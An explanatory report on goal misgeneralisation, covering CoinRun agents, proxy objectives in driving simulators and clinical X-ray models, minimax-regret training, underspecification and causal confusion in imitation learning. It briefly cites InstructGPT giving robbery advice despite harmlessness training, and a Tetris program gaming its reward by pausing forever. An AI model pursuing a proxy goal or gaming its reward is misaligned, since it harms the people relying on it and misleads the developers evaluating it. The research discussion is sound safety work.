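# Goal misgeneralisation in self-driving vehicles and clinical AI: how simulated and curated training data can hide the wrong objective, and how to test for it before deployment

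## What goal misgeneralisation is and how it differs from other failures

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a machine-learning model keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them towards a goal other than the one its designers intended, even though the signal that trained it was correct. This other goal is called a proxy objective, and in the training data it required nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal. The risk arises wherever developers train a model in one setting and use it in another. Makers of self-driving vehicles do this when they train on simulated roads and recorded drives, and makers of clinical AI do it when they train on old patient records.

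Suppose a driving model is trained in a simulator where a warning sign precedes every obstacle, so braking for the sign and braking for the obstacle produce the same behaviour. If the model learns to brake for signs, it will not slow down for a fallen tree on a real road with no sign before it, though it stays perfectly centred in its lane. It will also make a smooth emergency stop at a sign that a road crew forgot to remove. Or suppose an X-ray model is trained to detect collapsed lungs using a hospital archive in which most patients with that diagnosis already had a chest drain, the tube that treats it, when they were X-rayed. If the model learns to find drains, in an emergency department it will miss untreated patients and flag those who still have a drain but whose lungs have re-expanded. The tree without a sign and the collapsed lung without a drain are distinguishing cases, situations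 in which following the proxy and following the intended goal lead to different behaviour.

### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation uses CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past deadly obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin.

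Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself towards those that earn reward. They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could still reach. The agent went on dodging enemies and clearing obstacles, and mostly ran straight past the coin to the end of the level. (They first called this an "objective robustness failure"; a later version of the paper took over the term goal misgeneralisation.)

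The agent did sometimes pick up the moved coin, which could look like partial success. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that an agent with the same training got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a crude program that cycled at random through rightward moves got it in 55.50%. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and also made the coin invisible. Their agent earned nearly the same reward as before, because it was bumping into coins on its way somewhere else.

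It is less obvious exactly where the agent was going. It had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward lay ahead. Koch and colleagues compared the critic's estimates over 950 images and found them much higher at the end of the level, while the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the actor ran through it and kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. So "reach the end of the level" describes the critic fairly well and "move right" describes the actor better, a difference that would never have shown up in ordinary levels.

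To try to fix this, the researchers trained further agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels, and the agents ignored the coin less often as that share rose. The 2% share probably reduced the failure without preventing it, although *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) cites the result as showing prevention. A commenter on the team's blog post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), took the chart to show that 2% cut the failures to about a third, and noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as more levels had randomly placed coins. The share needed also varies by task. In three other maze games, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels needed about 10% distinguishing levels in two games and about 1%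 in the third.

### The definition

Shah and colleagues offer a definition that applies to any learning system. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if developers can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a model from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if an observer can view that behaviour, without any tuning, as pursuing that goal well. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The model need not represent a goal internally or desire to reach one.

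They added the capability condition. Koch and colleagues required only that the agent act in a goal-directed way and earn little reward.

CoinRun is a slightly awkward example under this condition. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, examined a CoinRun agent's internal state and found signs that it does not represent the coin at all. jbkjr and Langosco had found some sensitivity to the coin in their agent, but could not say how it worked. An agent that cannot detect a coin would have to learn to do so before it could collect one on purpose. Quick tuning might still achieve that, since the running and jumping would carry over, and Shah and colleagues call their notion of capability provisional. But if it is this hard to tell whether the standard example meets the condition, a claim that some car or scanner "could have done the right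 thing" needs its own evidence.

### Capability failures, misspecified objectives and shortcuts

In a capability failure, the model cannot perceive or do what the new setting requires. Shah and colleagues produced both this and goal misgeneralisation in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode, and in training a partner bot usually showed it the right order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent showed goal misgeneralisation. It followed the partner around all the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, even though its inputs included its past rewards, and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

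Results like that underlie the usual argument for the distinction, that competence aimed at the wrong target can do more harm than incompetence. The argument is weaker on the road, where Koch and colleagues' own example of a failure with limited damage is a self-driving car that fails to brake. A better reason to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from capability failures is that they need different repairs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a planning system in which one component predicts what each action would lead to and another scores the predicted outcomes. Better prediction should reduce capability failures, but it can make matters worse if the scoring is biased, because the system then plans more skilfully for the wrong outcome. If an engineer blames the fallen-tree crash on poor vision and fits a sharper camera, the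 car may just spot warning signs from further away.

A misspecified objective is a reward, label or rule that is itself wrong. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. Koch and colleagues distinguish the two failures by how the system scores on its training reward. A system that exploits a bad reward still scores highly on it, whereas a system with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly. The X-ray case could be either failure, depending on where the labels came from. If radiologists labelled each image for collapsed lung, the drain detector misgeneralised. If someone saved money by using "drain inserted" in the billing record as a stand-in for the diagnosis, the objective was misspecified, because the model did what its labels rewarded.

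Shortcut learning is the failure most similar to goal misgeneralisation. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it, such as the grass behind a cow. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the shapes by location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the researchers controlled for location.

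A network that sorted every image perfectly by location would also score at chance on such a test, so accuracy alone cannot show whether a model has broken down or is doing a different task well. Goal misgeneralisation covers only the second case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a different distinction, in which shortcut learning concerns shortcuts in behaviour, while goal misgeneralisation concerns shortcuts in the reward that the behaviour seems to serve. CoinRun fits their description of goal misgeneralisation because the agent had no fixed sequence of moves to repeat, yet found its way to the wrong place through levels it had never seen.

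### Can a classifier have a goal?

An X-ray model takes in an image and outputs a score. It does not plan and receives no information about the consequences of its output, so the term "goal" may not be meaningful here.

On a strict reading, the term "goal misgeneralisation" applies only to policies, meaning models that choose actions over time. Koch and colleagues define it for reinforcement learning. Their formal version compares two explanations of a recorded path, which could come from an agent heading for some goal or from a "device" that maps each observation to an action by a fixed rule. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it crossed a memorised route. A model that only gives an image a single score produces no path to analyse in this way. Ngo and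 colleagues describe a stricter criterion, that a policy chooses its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to favoured outcomes, and they leave open how far existing networks do this.

The behavioural reading counts a model as having a goal if it behaves as if aimed at a target. Shah and colleagues take this view. Their examples include a skin-lesion classifier that responded to rulers in the photograph and a pneumonia classifier that responded to the hospital where the X-ray was taken. They say that one *can* interpret these cases as goal misgeneralisation, and the evidence supports little more than that. They credit the classifiers with "image feature detection", but a model that detects rulers very well may be far from able to recognise a melanoma. To meet their capability condition, someone would have to show that light retraining turns the ruler detector into a tumour detector.

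The behavioural reading is still more useful for comparing cars with clinics, so the rest of this report uses it. The two readings mostly agree about models that steer a vehicle or recommend a series of treatments. They differ on classifiers, which include most diagnostic software and the components of a car that label pedestrians and signs. A strict reader would call such failures in a classifier shortcut learning rather than goal misgeneralisation.

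### Why both industries train on substitutes

Developers of self-driving vehicles and clinical AI cannot let an untrained model practise on the public. Vehicle developers can use a driving simulator, a program that generates roads, traffic and sensor readings and calculates the result of each action. It lets them repeat a scenario such as a child running into the road thousands of times without putting anyone at risk. They can also use driving logs, which are recordings of a vehicle's sensor readings and its driver's actions. Logs show real streets and human decisions but few crashes, because crashes are rare. Clinical AI developers usually rely on curated data, which are records that someone has selected, cleaned and labelled. Because expert labels are expensive and privacy rules limit sharing, they often have to work with what a handful of hospitals have already collected.

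All of these differ from the setting of use. Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the mix of situations in training and the mix in use. For simulators, engineers speak of the reality gap, meaning the differences between simulated and real settings that change how a system behaves. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that this gap can result from shortcut learning, in which a model adapts to narrow details of the simulation.

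Some of the substitutes are harder to repair than others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method for preventing the failure assumes that developers can train on distinguishing cases once they have identified them, and that the reward is reliable in those cases. The first assumption is reasonable for a simulator, because developers can delete the warning signs and run the training again. An archive contains images only of patients who came to the hospital. If nearly all of those with collapsed lungs had drains, images of collapsed lungs without drains have to come from another hospital.

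### Three questions for any failure

Whether the given objective was right depends on the reward or label that the failing behaviour would have received, not on what the designers intended. Records of that reward or label can be poor. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store despite training meant to make it harmless. Its developers had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so the raters might have approved of the advice. Without knowing how they would have scored a refusal, nobody can tell whether the model's goal misgeneralised or the raters' instructions were bad.

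A model's behaviour in similar cases can help show whether it was able to do the right thing. A car that brakes for unsigned obstacles in daylight but not at night probably has a problem with its vision. The definition gives a more direct test, which is to fine-tune the model briefly on the cases it got wrong and check whether it learns them much faster than a new model would.

Of the three questions, whether one alternative objective explains the behaviour across cases is the easiest to answer too generously, because after the event anyone can say that a system's goal was to do exactly what it did. Koch and colleagues rule this out by requiring that a goal help predict what the system will do next, as "move right" predicted the run through the wall. One crash or one missed diagnosis is not enough to show this. The car that hit the fallen tree might brake only for signs, or it might fail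 to recognise tree trunks, and only the needless stop at the forgotten sign distinguishes the two explanations.

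## Why good training and test scores can hide a wrong objective

A fallen tree or a forgotten sign would reveal that a car brakes for signs rather than hazards, but only if the car meets one before release. Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out how rare such cases must be for a model to get them all wrong and still score well in training.

### A formal model of the failure

Abdel Sadek and colleagues model the world as a set of *levels*, which are situations the system might face, such as a maze layout or a stretch of road. A policy's *return* is its total score in a level, calculated differently for the intended goal and the proxy. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than some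 amount C. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, and the rest are non-distinguishing. They call this increase from α to β a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift.

Training usually ends with a good policy, not a perfect one. The tolerance ε is the amount by which the policy's average return may fall short of the best possible. With returns on a scale from 0 to 1, Theorem 1 is as follows:

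> If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that falls short by at most ε in training but, in deployment, pursues the proxy perfectly and falls short on the intended goal by more than βC.

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy on every level, at the expense of the intended goal on distinguishing levels. In training, it loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average shortfall is at most α, which is within ε. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

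If α = 0.001, ε = 0.005 and β = 0.2, and a policy that follows the proxy loses the entire return of 1 in every distinguishing level, then its shortfall in training is 0.001, a fifth of the tolerance ε. Its shortfall in deployment is 0.2, 200 times as large. (The loss must exceed C, so C can be arbitrarily close to 1 but must stay below it.)

Developers rarely know ε, because nobody knows the best possible return on a real road. Adding distinguishing cases also doesn't help much if a policy that pursues the proxy loses little in them. A policy that loses more than C in each of these cases has a training shortfall above αC, so training to within ε is certain to exclude it only if αC is at least ε. Training therefore needs more distinguishing cases when the loss in each is smaller.

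The size of the shortfall also doesn't show how much harm it does. A shortfall of 0.2 might come from a car that takes slow routes or from one that hits people. For this reason, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, criticise comparisons with the best possible policy and propose comparing the system's results with what would happen if nobody deployed it. For an X-ray model, that would be the hospital's existing way of reading images.

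### The same arithmetic in a hospital

Suppose a hospital archive holds 10,000 chest X-rays, 1,000 of them from patients with a collapsed lung. (All numbers here are invented.) Of those 1,000 patients, 950 have a chest drain, as do 90 of the 9,000 patients without a collapsed lung. A model learns only to detect drains, which it does perfectly. The hospital then moves it to an emergency department with the same number of patients, where only 5% of those with a collapsed lung have a drain yet.

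| | Archive | Emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 950 | 50 |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 50 | 950 |
| No collapsed lung, drain | 90 | 90 |
| No collapsed lung, no drain | 8,910 | 8,910 |
| Sensitivity (share of collapsed lungs found) | 95% | 5% |
| Specificity (share of other patients cleared) | 99% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 89.6% |

The distinguishing cases in the archive are the 50 images that show a collapsed lung without a drain and the 90 that show a drain without a collapsed lung. The drain detector gets all of them wrong, but they make up only 1.4% of the images, so its accuracy is still 98.6%. A team that saw this score might well attribute the errors to blurred images and mistaken labels.

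In the emergency department, the share of distinguishing cases rises to 10.4%. Accuracy falls by only nine points because most patients have neither a collapsed lung nor a drain. But the model now misses 950 of the 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung. A model that labelled every lung normal would be slightly more accurate, at 90%.

A model that recognised collapsed lungs rather than drains could have the same archive scores, with its 50 misses spread across patients with and without drains. The drain detector misses only patients without drains, but none of the three summary scores reflects this difference.

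### How many distinguishing cases training needs

Theorem 1 shows only that a bad policy can pass. To find out whether training would produce one, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games in which a mouse moves around a grid maze. In the first, the mouse has to reach cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys and uses them up opening chests. Most training mazes in the third game had 3 keys and 10 chests, so it made sense to pick up every key. The test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests.

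The team first used domain randomisation, a standard method that draws training levels at random from a fixed mix, and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The thresholds given earlier, about 10% for the corner and key games and about 1% for the dish game, come from these experiments. Agents trained below these thresholds still did well in ordinary mazes and at the proxy in distinguishing mazes, so they had kept their abilities.

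These are high thresholds. An agent that ignores the cheese in 1% of mazes loses at most about 1% of the available reward, and in the corner game ordinary training did not recover even that small loss. Much longer training helped only slightly in the dish game. If the thresholds for driving were near 10%, recorded drives would be a poor source of training cases, because the relevant events are rare on real roads.

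### Training against the worst case

Minimax-regret training is an alternative to optimising average return. *Regret* is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy gets there. A second program, called the adversary, searches for the levels where the policy's regret is highest, and the policy trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is highest in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary supplies more of those mazes until the mouse learns to look for cheese.

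The adversary has to look for high regret rather than just low scores, because some maze levels offer little reward to any policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training on the worst-case score can still produce goal misgeneralisation when such levels exist.

Theorem 2 gives a guarantee for the regret method. Any policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever mix of the available levels deployment contains. A policy that acted perfectly in every level would have zero regret, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every mix, including the one in deployment. With the earlier numbers, the shortfall in deployment could be at most 0.005 instead of 0.2, and this limit would not depend on α or β.

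This argument requires the policy's observations to identify which level it is in. If they do not, there may be no single policy that is best in every level, and the guarantee weakens by the smallest worst-case regret that any one policy could achieve. Cars and clinical models normally have incomplete information of this kind. A car's cameras cannot see a child behind a parked van, and a single X-ray does not show how the patient was an hour ago.

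In the maze games the method did better than domain randomisation, though not always. One version drew mazes from the ordinary training mix, stored those with high regret and replayed them. Another also made small random edits to the stored mazes. In the corner game, every regret-based version succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, while domain randomisation failed. When a separate algorithm calculated the exact best return for each maze, the editing version succeeded in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero that the team tried.

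Replay alone can reuse only mazes it has already drawn, so it failed once distinguishing mazes became rare enough. When the training mix contained none, the editing version could succeed only if its edits could create them. The editing version also struggled when the researchers did not have the exact best return for a maze and had to estimate it from the agent's highest score there. In the key game, agents rarely did well in a distinguishing maze by luck, so this estimate was too low and the editing version did worse than domain randomisation. Nobody can calculate the exact best return for a motorway merge or a course of treatment, so this weaker result is probably more relevant to self-driving cars and clinical AI.

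Theorem 2 assumes that developers can train on distinguishing cases and that the reward is correct in them. Even in a simulator, developers can't train on fallen trees if nobody has built them in. The reward may also be wrong in distinguishing cases, because developers usually design it with ordinary cases in mind. Suppose that a driving simulator penalises a car for crossing a solid line. The penalty is nearly always correct, but it also applies when the car crosses the line to get round a fallen tree. An adversary that finds many such levels will then reinforce the wrong behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in these corner cases.

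Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried to improve generalisation without a reward for the new levels. They trained an agent in mazes where the cheese always lay in a region at the upper right, and gave 300 of its runs to GPT-4 Turbo, a language model. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified the problem that the cheese and its location could not be told apart. They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere, asked GPT-4 to pick the better run in each of 1,800 pairs, and used those preferences as the reward for the rest of training in the original mazes. The agent generalised better for seven of the region sizes they tried and no better for three. It did not improve when the region was a single square, which meant the cheese was always in the corner during training.

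### Equal scores, different models

Theorem 1 does not determine which of the good-enough policies training will produce. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied the corresponding question for predictive models. They call a training pipeline *underspecified* if it could return many models with nearly equal scores on held-out data from the training source. When those models behave differently in other settings, the test score cannot be used to identify the good ones. Which one training produces depends on something arbitrary, such as the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting values.

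D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, in which a model without the fault would score just as well, from what they call a structural failure, in which the training data favour the shortcut. For example, doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect, and they may know things that the photograph does not show. The best-scoring model then has to use the ink, and retraining will reproduce the fault. The chest-drain archive could be a case of either. If every collapsed lung is easy to see, a model that reads lungs can score 100% without using the drain. If some are hard to see, the drain adds information, and the best-scoring model will use both the lung and the drain.

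To detect underspecification, the team retrained the same model several times with small arbitrary changes, then ran stress tests on behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover. Ten models for diabetic eye disease differed only in their starting values for the last stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images from that camera (287 against 3,712) did not easily explain the difference. The evidence from ten models for skin conditions was weaker, but their results for one skin type varied more than chance would suggest.

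Their test of a kidney model comes closer to identifying a proxy. The model predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. Hospitals usually run the relevant blood test in the morning, and a test at another hour can mean that staff are already watching the patient closely. The team trained 15 versions with similar scores, then shifted the time of day in the records used for testing and removed blood tests that the diagnosis does not need. Scores fell and spread further apart. In two versions that differed only in their random seed, these changes altered decisions mostly for different patients. A version trained without time stamps scored just as well on the ordinary test data, so good scores did not require them. This is good evidence that the models relied partly on hospital routine, but it does not show that any of them had learned to track routine instead of kidney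 injury.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same effect in agents that clearly kept their abilities. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, changing only the random seed, and then gave each agent a choice between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. Most preferred the gem to a red line. When the line was green, many chose the line and others the gem, and most still moved efficiently. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute much of this to whether an agent had learned to detect yellow through the red or the green channel of the image. In a later batch of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, and a test on the original task would not have picked it out.

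Besides chance, the training data and the order of training can affect which cues or goals a model learns. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed that spurious correlations can skew the data enough for simple classifiers to rely on them even in easy tasks, where one would expect the classifiers to succeed. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to seek either one object or two in succession, then gave them a choice between pairs of objects. The agents' choices tended to depend more on shape than on colour, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. A car trained first in a simulator and then on recorded drives also learns in stages, but the mazes are too simple to show whether a proxy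 the car learned early would persist.

Later medical work has measured how much the arbitrary choice of model matters to individual patients. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 image classifiers in groups of 50 that differed only in the starting values of their last layer. In the main experiments, the models in each group did not differ significantly in accuracy, except for two models in one group. Yet the share of images that received conflicting predictions ranged from 1.2% to 50%, depending on the task and network. The team recommends running several models and sending the cases on which they disagree to a doctor. This might catch a proxy that only some of the models had learned, but not one that they all shared, such as the presence of a drain, because the models would then agree. The team did find images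 that every model got wrong in the same way.

Picking the model with the highest test score does not solve the problem either. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 versions of a genetic predictor of eye pressure and found that performance on British test subjects was only weakly related to performance on non-British ones (a rank correlation of 0.135). *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) reports simulated comparisons between medical-imaging methods whose scores vary by about one percentage point from seed to seed. It concludes that a lead of less than about three points is unreliable, and that a bigger test set does not help when the lead is one point. Its estimates of seed variation come from small datasets, so they may overstate the problem for large ones.

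A higher test score can even go with worse performance on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports an experiment on coloured digits in which many training labels were wrong. The models with higher test accuracy did worse once the link between colour and digit weakened. Some methods try to predict a model's performance on new, unlabelled data, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current ones fail on datasets with strong spurious correlations, where developers worried about proxies would most want them.

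Developers can sometimes specify more of what they want from a model without making it perform worse. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) used records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. Two kinds of model trained on these records predicted that survival would sometimes rise with a more advanced stage of cancer. The team asked clinicians which relationships should run in only one direction and built the answers into a model as constraints, with no loss of performance. This method works for requirements that doctors can state in advance, but they would not think to tell a model to ignore chest drains until somebody suspected that it was relying on them.

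### How many test cases it takes to notice

Distinguishing cases that are rare can be missing from tests as well as from training data. If they make up a share α of the source of test cases, the chance that n independent tests include none of them is (1 − α)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−αn). To bring this below 5%, n must be at least ln 20 / α, or about 3/α. With α = 0.001, a tester needs about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one distinguishing case.

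The same formula limits what we can conclude from a clean test record. A system that fails at a rate p will pass n tests in a row with a probability of about e^(−pn), which is below 5% once p exceeds 3/n. So if a system passes all n tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

Suppose a self-driving car passes 30,000 independent simulated scenarios without a failure. Its failure rate in scenarios of that kind is then below about 1 in 10,000. If 1 in 1,000 of the scenarios is distinguishing, the car has passed about 30 distinguishing cases, which a car that always followed the proxy would have failed. But 30 passes show only that the tested car's failure rate in such cases is below about 10%. If distinguishing cases make up a fifth of the situations the car meets in use, it might still fail in up to 2% of all situations.

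If only 1 in 100,000 scenarios distinguishes the proxy from the intended objective, there is a 74% chance that a test set of 30,000 contains none. A car that always follows the proxy could then pass every test and still fail in a fifth of the situations it meets on the road. The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are independent. If engineers produced the 30,000 scenarios by varying the speed and weather in 300 basic ones, the effective number of tests may be much closer to 300, which would only bound the failure rate at 1%.

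*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies this reasoning to road mileage. The American road death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years. Even then, the result would hold only for the same software on a similar mix of roads. If nearly every obstacle on the test routes had a warning sign, the company would learn very little about how its cars handle obstacles without one.

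A random test set has the same weakness. Developers usually set aside part of their data at random for testing, and that part has about the same α as the rest. D'Amour and colleagues point out that such a test supports conclusions only about average performance on future data from the same source. In a random tenth of the chest-drain archive, about 5 of the 100 patients with a collapsed lung would have no drain. The drain detector would miss those 5 and again score about 95% sensitivity. Testing it on ten times as many X-rays from the same hospital would narrow the margin of error, but the estimate would stay at about 95%. Testing it on just twenty X-rays of collapsed lungs without drains would reveal the problem, because it would miss all twenty.

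## How simulators and driving logs teach driving models proxies

The example of the car that brakes for warning signs used an invented simulator, but real driving data contain proxies too. One of the best documented is the car's recent behaviour. A driver who is braking now will usually still be braking a tenth of a second later, so a model can predict most of a driver's actions without using any information about the road.

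### Imitating recorded drivers

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a model to output the action a human driver took at each recorded moment. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses two imagined models to show how this can fail. One is trained on images showing the view through the windscreen and also the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The other is trained on the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reproduce the recorded actions well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

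In the recordings, the driver brakes for a pedestrian, and braking turns on the brake indicator light. The light is therefore on in nearly every frame where the driver is braking, and a model trained on these recordings can learn to brake when the light is on. When that model drives, the light comes on only if the model brakes, and the model brakes only if the light is on, so it never starts braking. Mistaking something correlated with the driver's action for its cause is called causal confusion. Tests on held-out recordings don't reveal the problem, because in them a human driver's braking still turns on the light.

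Developers can mask a brake light, but a car's speed and past positions also partly reveal its last action, and a driving model needs some of that information. De Haan and colleagues printed the player's previous action on the screen of several video games. In Pong, models given this information predicted held-out actions better but played worse. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A model given the car's past positions fitted held-out recordings better than one without them (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove little more than half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, though collision counts varied widely.

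Some researchers do not accept the causal explanation and blame compounding errors instead. A cloned driver's small errors take it into situations that the recordings do not contain, where it makes larger errors. On this account, the car has a capability failure. Masking the suspect input helps distinguish the two explanations. If the car then drives better with less information, as it did in Wang and colleagues' experiment, reliance on that input is at least part of the problem.

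In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) identified a version of causal confusion in CARLA, an open-source simulator. Their models stopped too much and had trouble starting again, which the researchers call the inertia problem. A stopped car in the training data nearly always stays stopped at the next moment, so the model learns that low speed means no acceleration. The copycat problem is more general: a model that receives a history of observations can learn to repeat the last action.

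More data of the same kind may not help. If a camera records ten frames a second while a car waits 30 seconds at a red light, a model that always repeats the last action is right in 299 of the 300 frames and wrong only in the one where the driver pulls away. Recording a thousand more red lights leaves the error rate at 1 in 300. The frames where the driver pulls away are what Abdel Sadek and colleagues call distinguishing cases, with α at about 0.003. Once the model is driving, that one error keeps it at the light indefinitely. Codevilla and colleagues found that extra demonstrations brought diminishing returns and could even worsen driving in unfamiliar surroundings. They suggest that routine driving accumulates faster than variety does.

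In some tasks, copying an input is part of the exact solution. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* for a small module that corrects a large robot-control model. A human operator takes over when the robot errs, and the module learns the difference h − b between the human's action h and the robot's intended action b. If the module also receives b as an input, any function f that predicts h gives a correction f − b that fits equally well, and vice versa. The module can copy −b from its input, but it must then learn the human's entire action from a handful of takeovers, without the benefit of the large model's training. No amount of data changes this. When they withheld b, two hours of human data raised success at plugging in a real socket from 10.0% to 53.3%.

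Guo and colleagues contrast this with the inertia and copycat problems, in which the input only happens to predict the answer. A model that has learned to stay stopped whenever the car is stopped still makes an error each time the recorded driver pulls away. The brake light is closer to the exact case. If the light and the pedal change in the same frame, the rule "brake when the light is on" makes no errors in any number of recordings, so training never penalises it.

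Hidden influences can also bias imitation however much data there is. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, write each recorded action as the expert's intended action plus a disturbance. A long gust of wind might push a car's steering in this way. Behaviour cloning then learns

> expected action given the history = expected intended action given the history + expected disturbance given the history.

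The last term is not zero, because the gust can be inferred from the car's recent path. With more recordings, the estimate of the sum becomes more precise, but that term remains, so the model learns to reproduce the push along with the steering. The experiments used simulated robots and ticket pricing, so the size of this effect in driving is unknown.

### Scoring a model against a recording

An open-loop test compares the path a model plans with the path the recorded driver took, usually by averaging the distance between them over the next few seconds. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 75% of scenes in nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives, show straight driving. A model that carries on at its current speed will often stay close to the driver's path, so an open-loop score rewards the same habit that imitation teaches.

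Researchers tested the extent of this problem by removing the camera input. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a simple network using the car's own motion could beat elaborate systems, as recounted in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025). *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) reports that models got competitive results from only the car's own state and navigation signals. A good score on such data is therefore poor evidence that a model uses its cameras.

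That result does not show that camera-based models ignore the road. When Tang and colleagues set the speed input of one such model, VAD-tiny, to zero, its average path error rose from 0.74 to 6.94 metres. The model clearly depended on its speed input, but some of that dependence is legitimate, because any planner needs the vehicle's speed to predict where it will be in three seconds.

Benchmarks have since moved towards closed-loop tests, in which the model's actions change what happens next. Bench2Drive, which runs in CARLA, has 220 routes, and a model succeeds on a route only if it arrives without a collision or traffic violation. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports that AD-MLP, a small network that uses the car's own motion and no cameras, completed none of the routes. AD-MLP also had the worst open-loop error in the paper's comparison,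 3.64 metres, so even an open-loop test would have exposed it on these more varied scenes.

Another result from Huang and colleagues is better evidence that the two kinds of test can disagree. They trained one planner by imitation and another without it, using only lane positions and the predicted movements of other traffic. The second planner's open-loop error was more than three times as large (2.89 against 0.87 metres), but it succeeded at merging and overtaking more than twice as often (33.4% against 14.9%). NAVSIM, another recent benchmark, compromises by simulating the car's planned path without making other traffic react to it. Open-loop scores are also still used, and Tang and colleagues' main evaluation relies on them.

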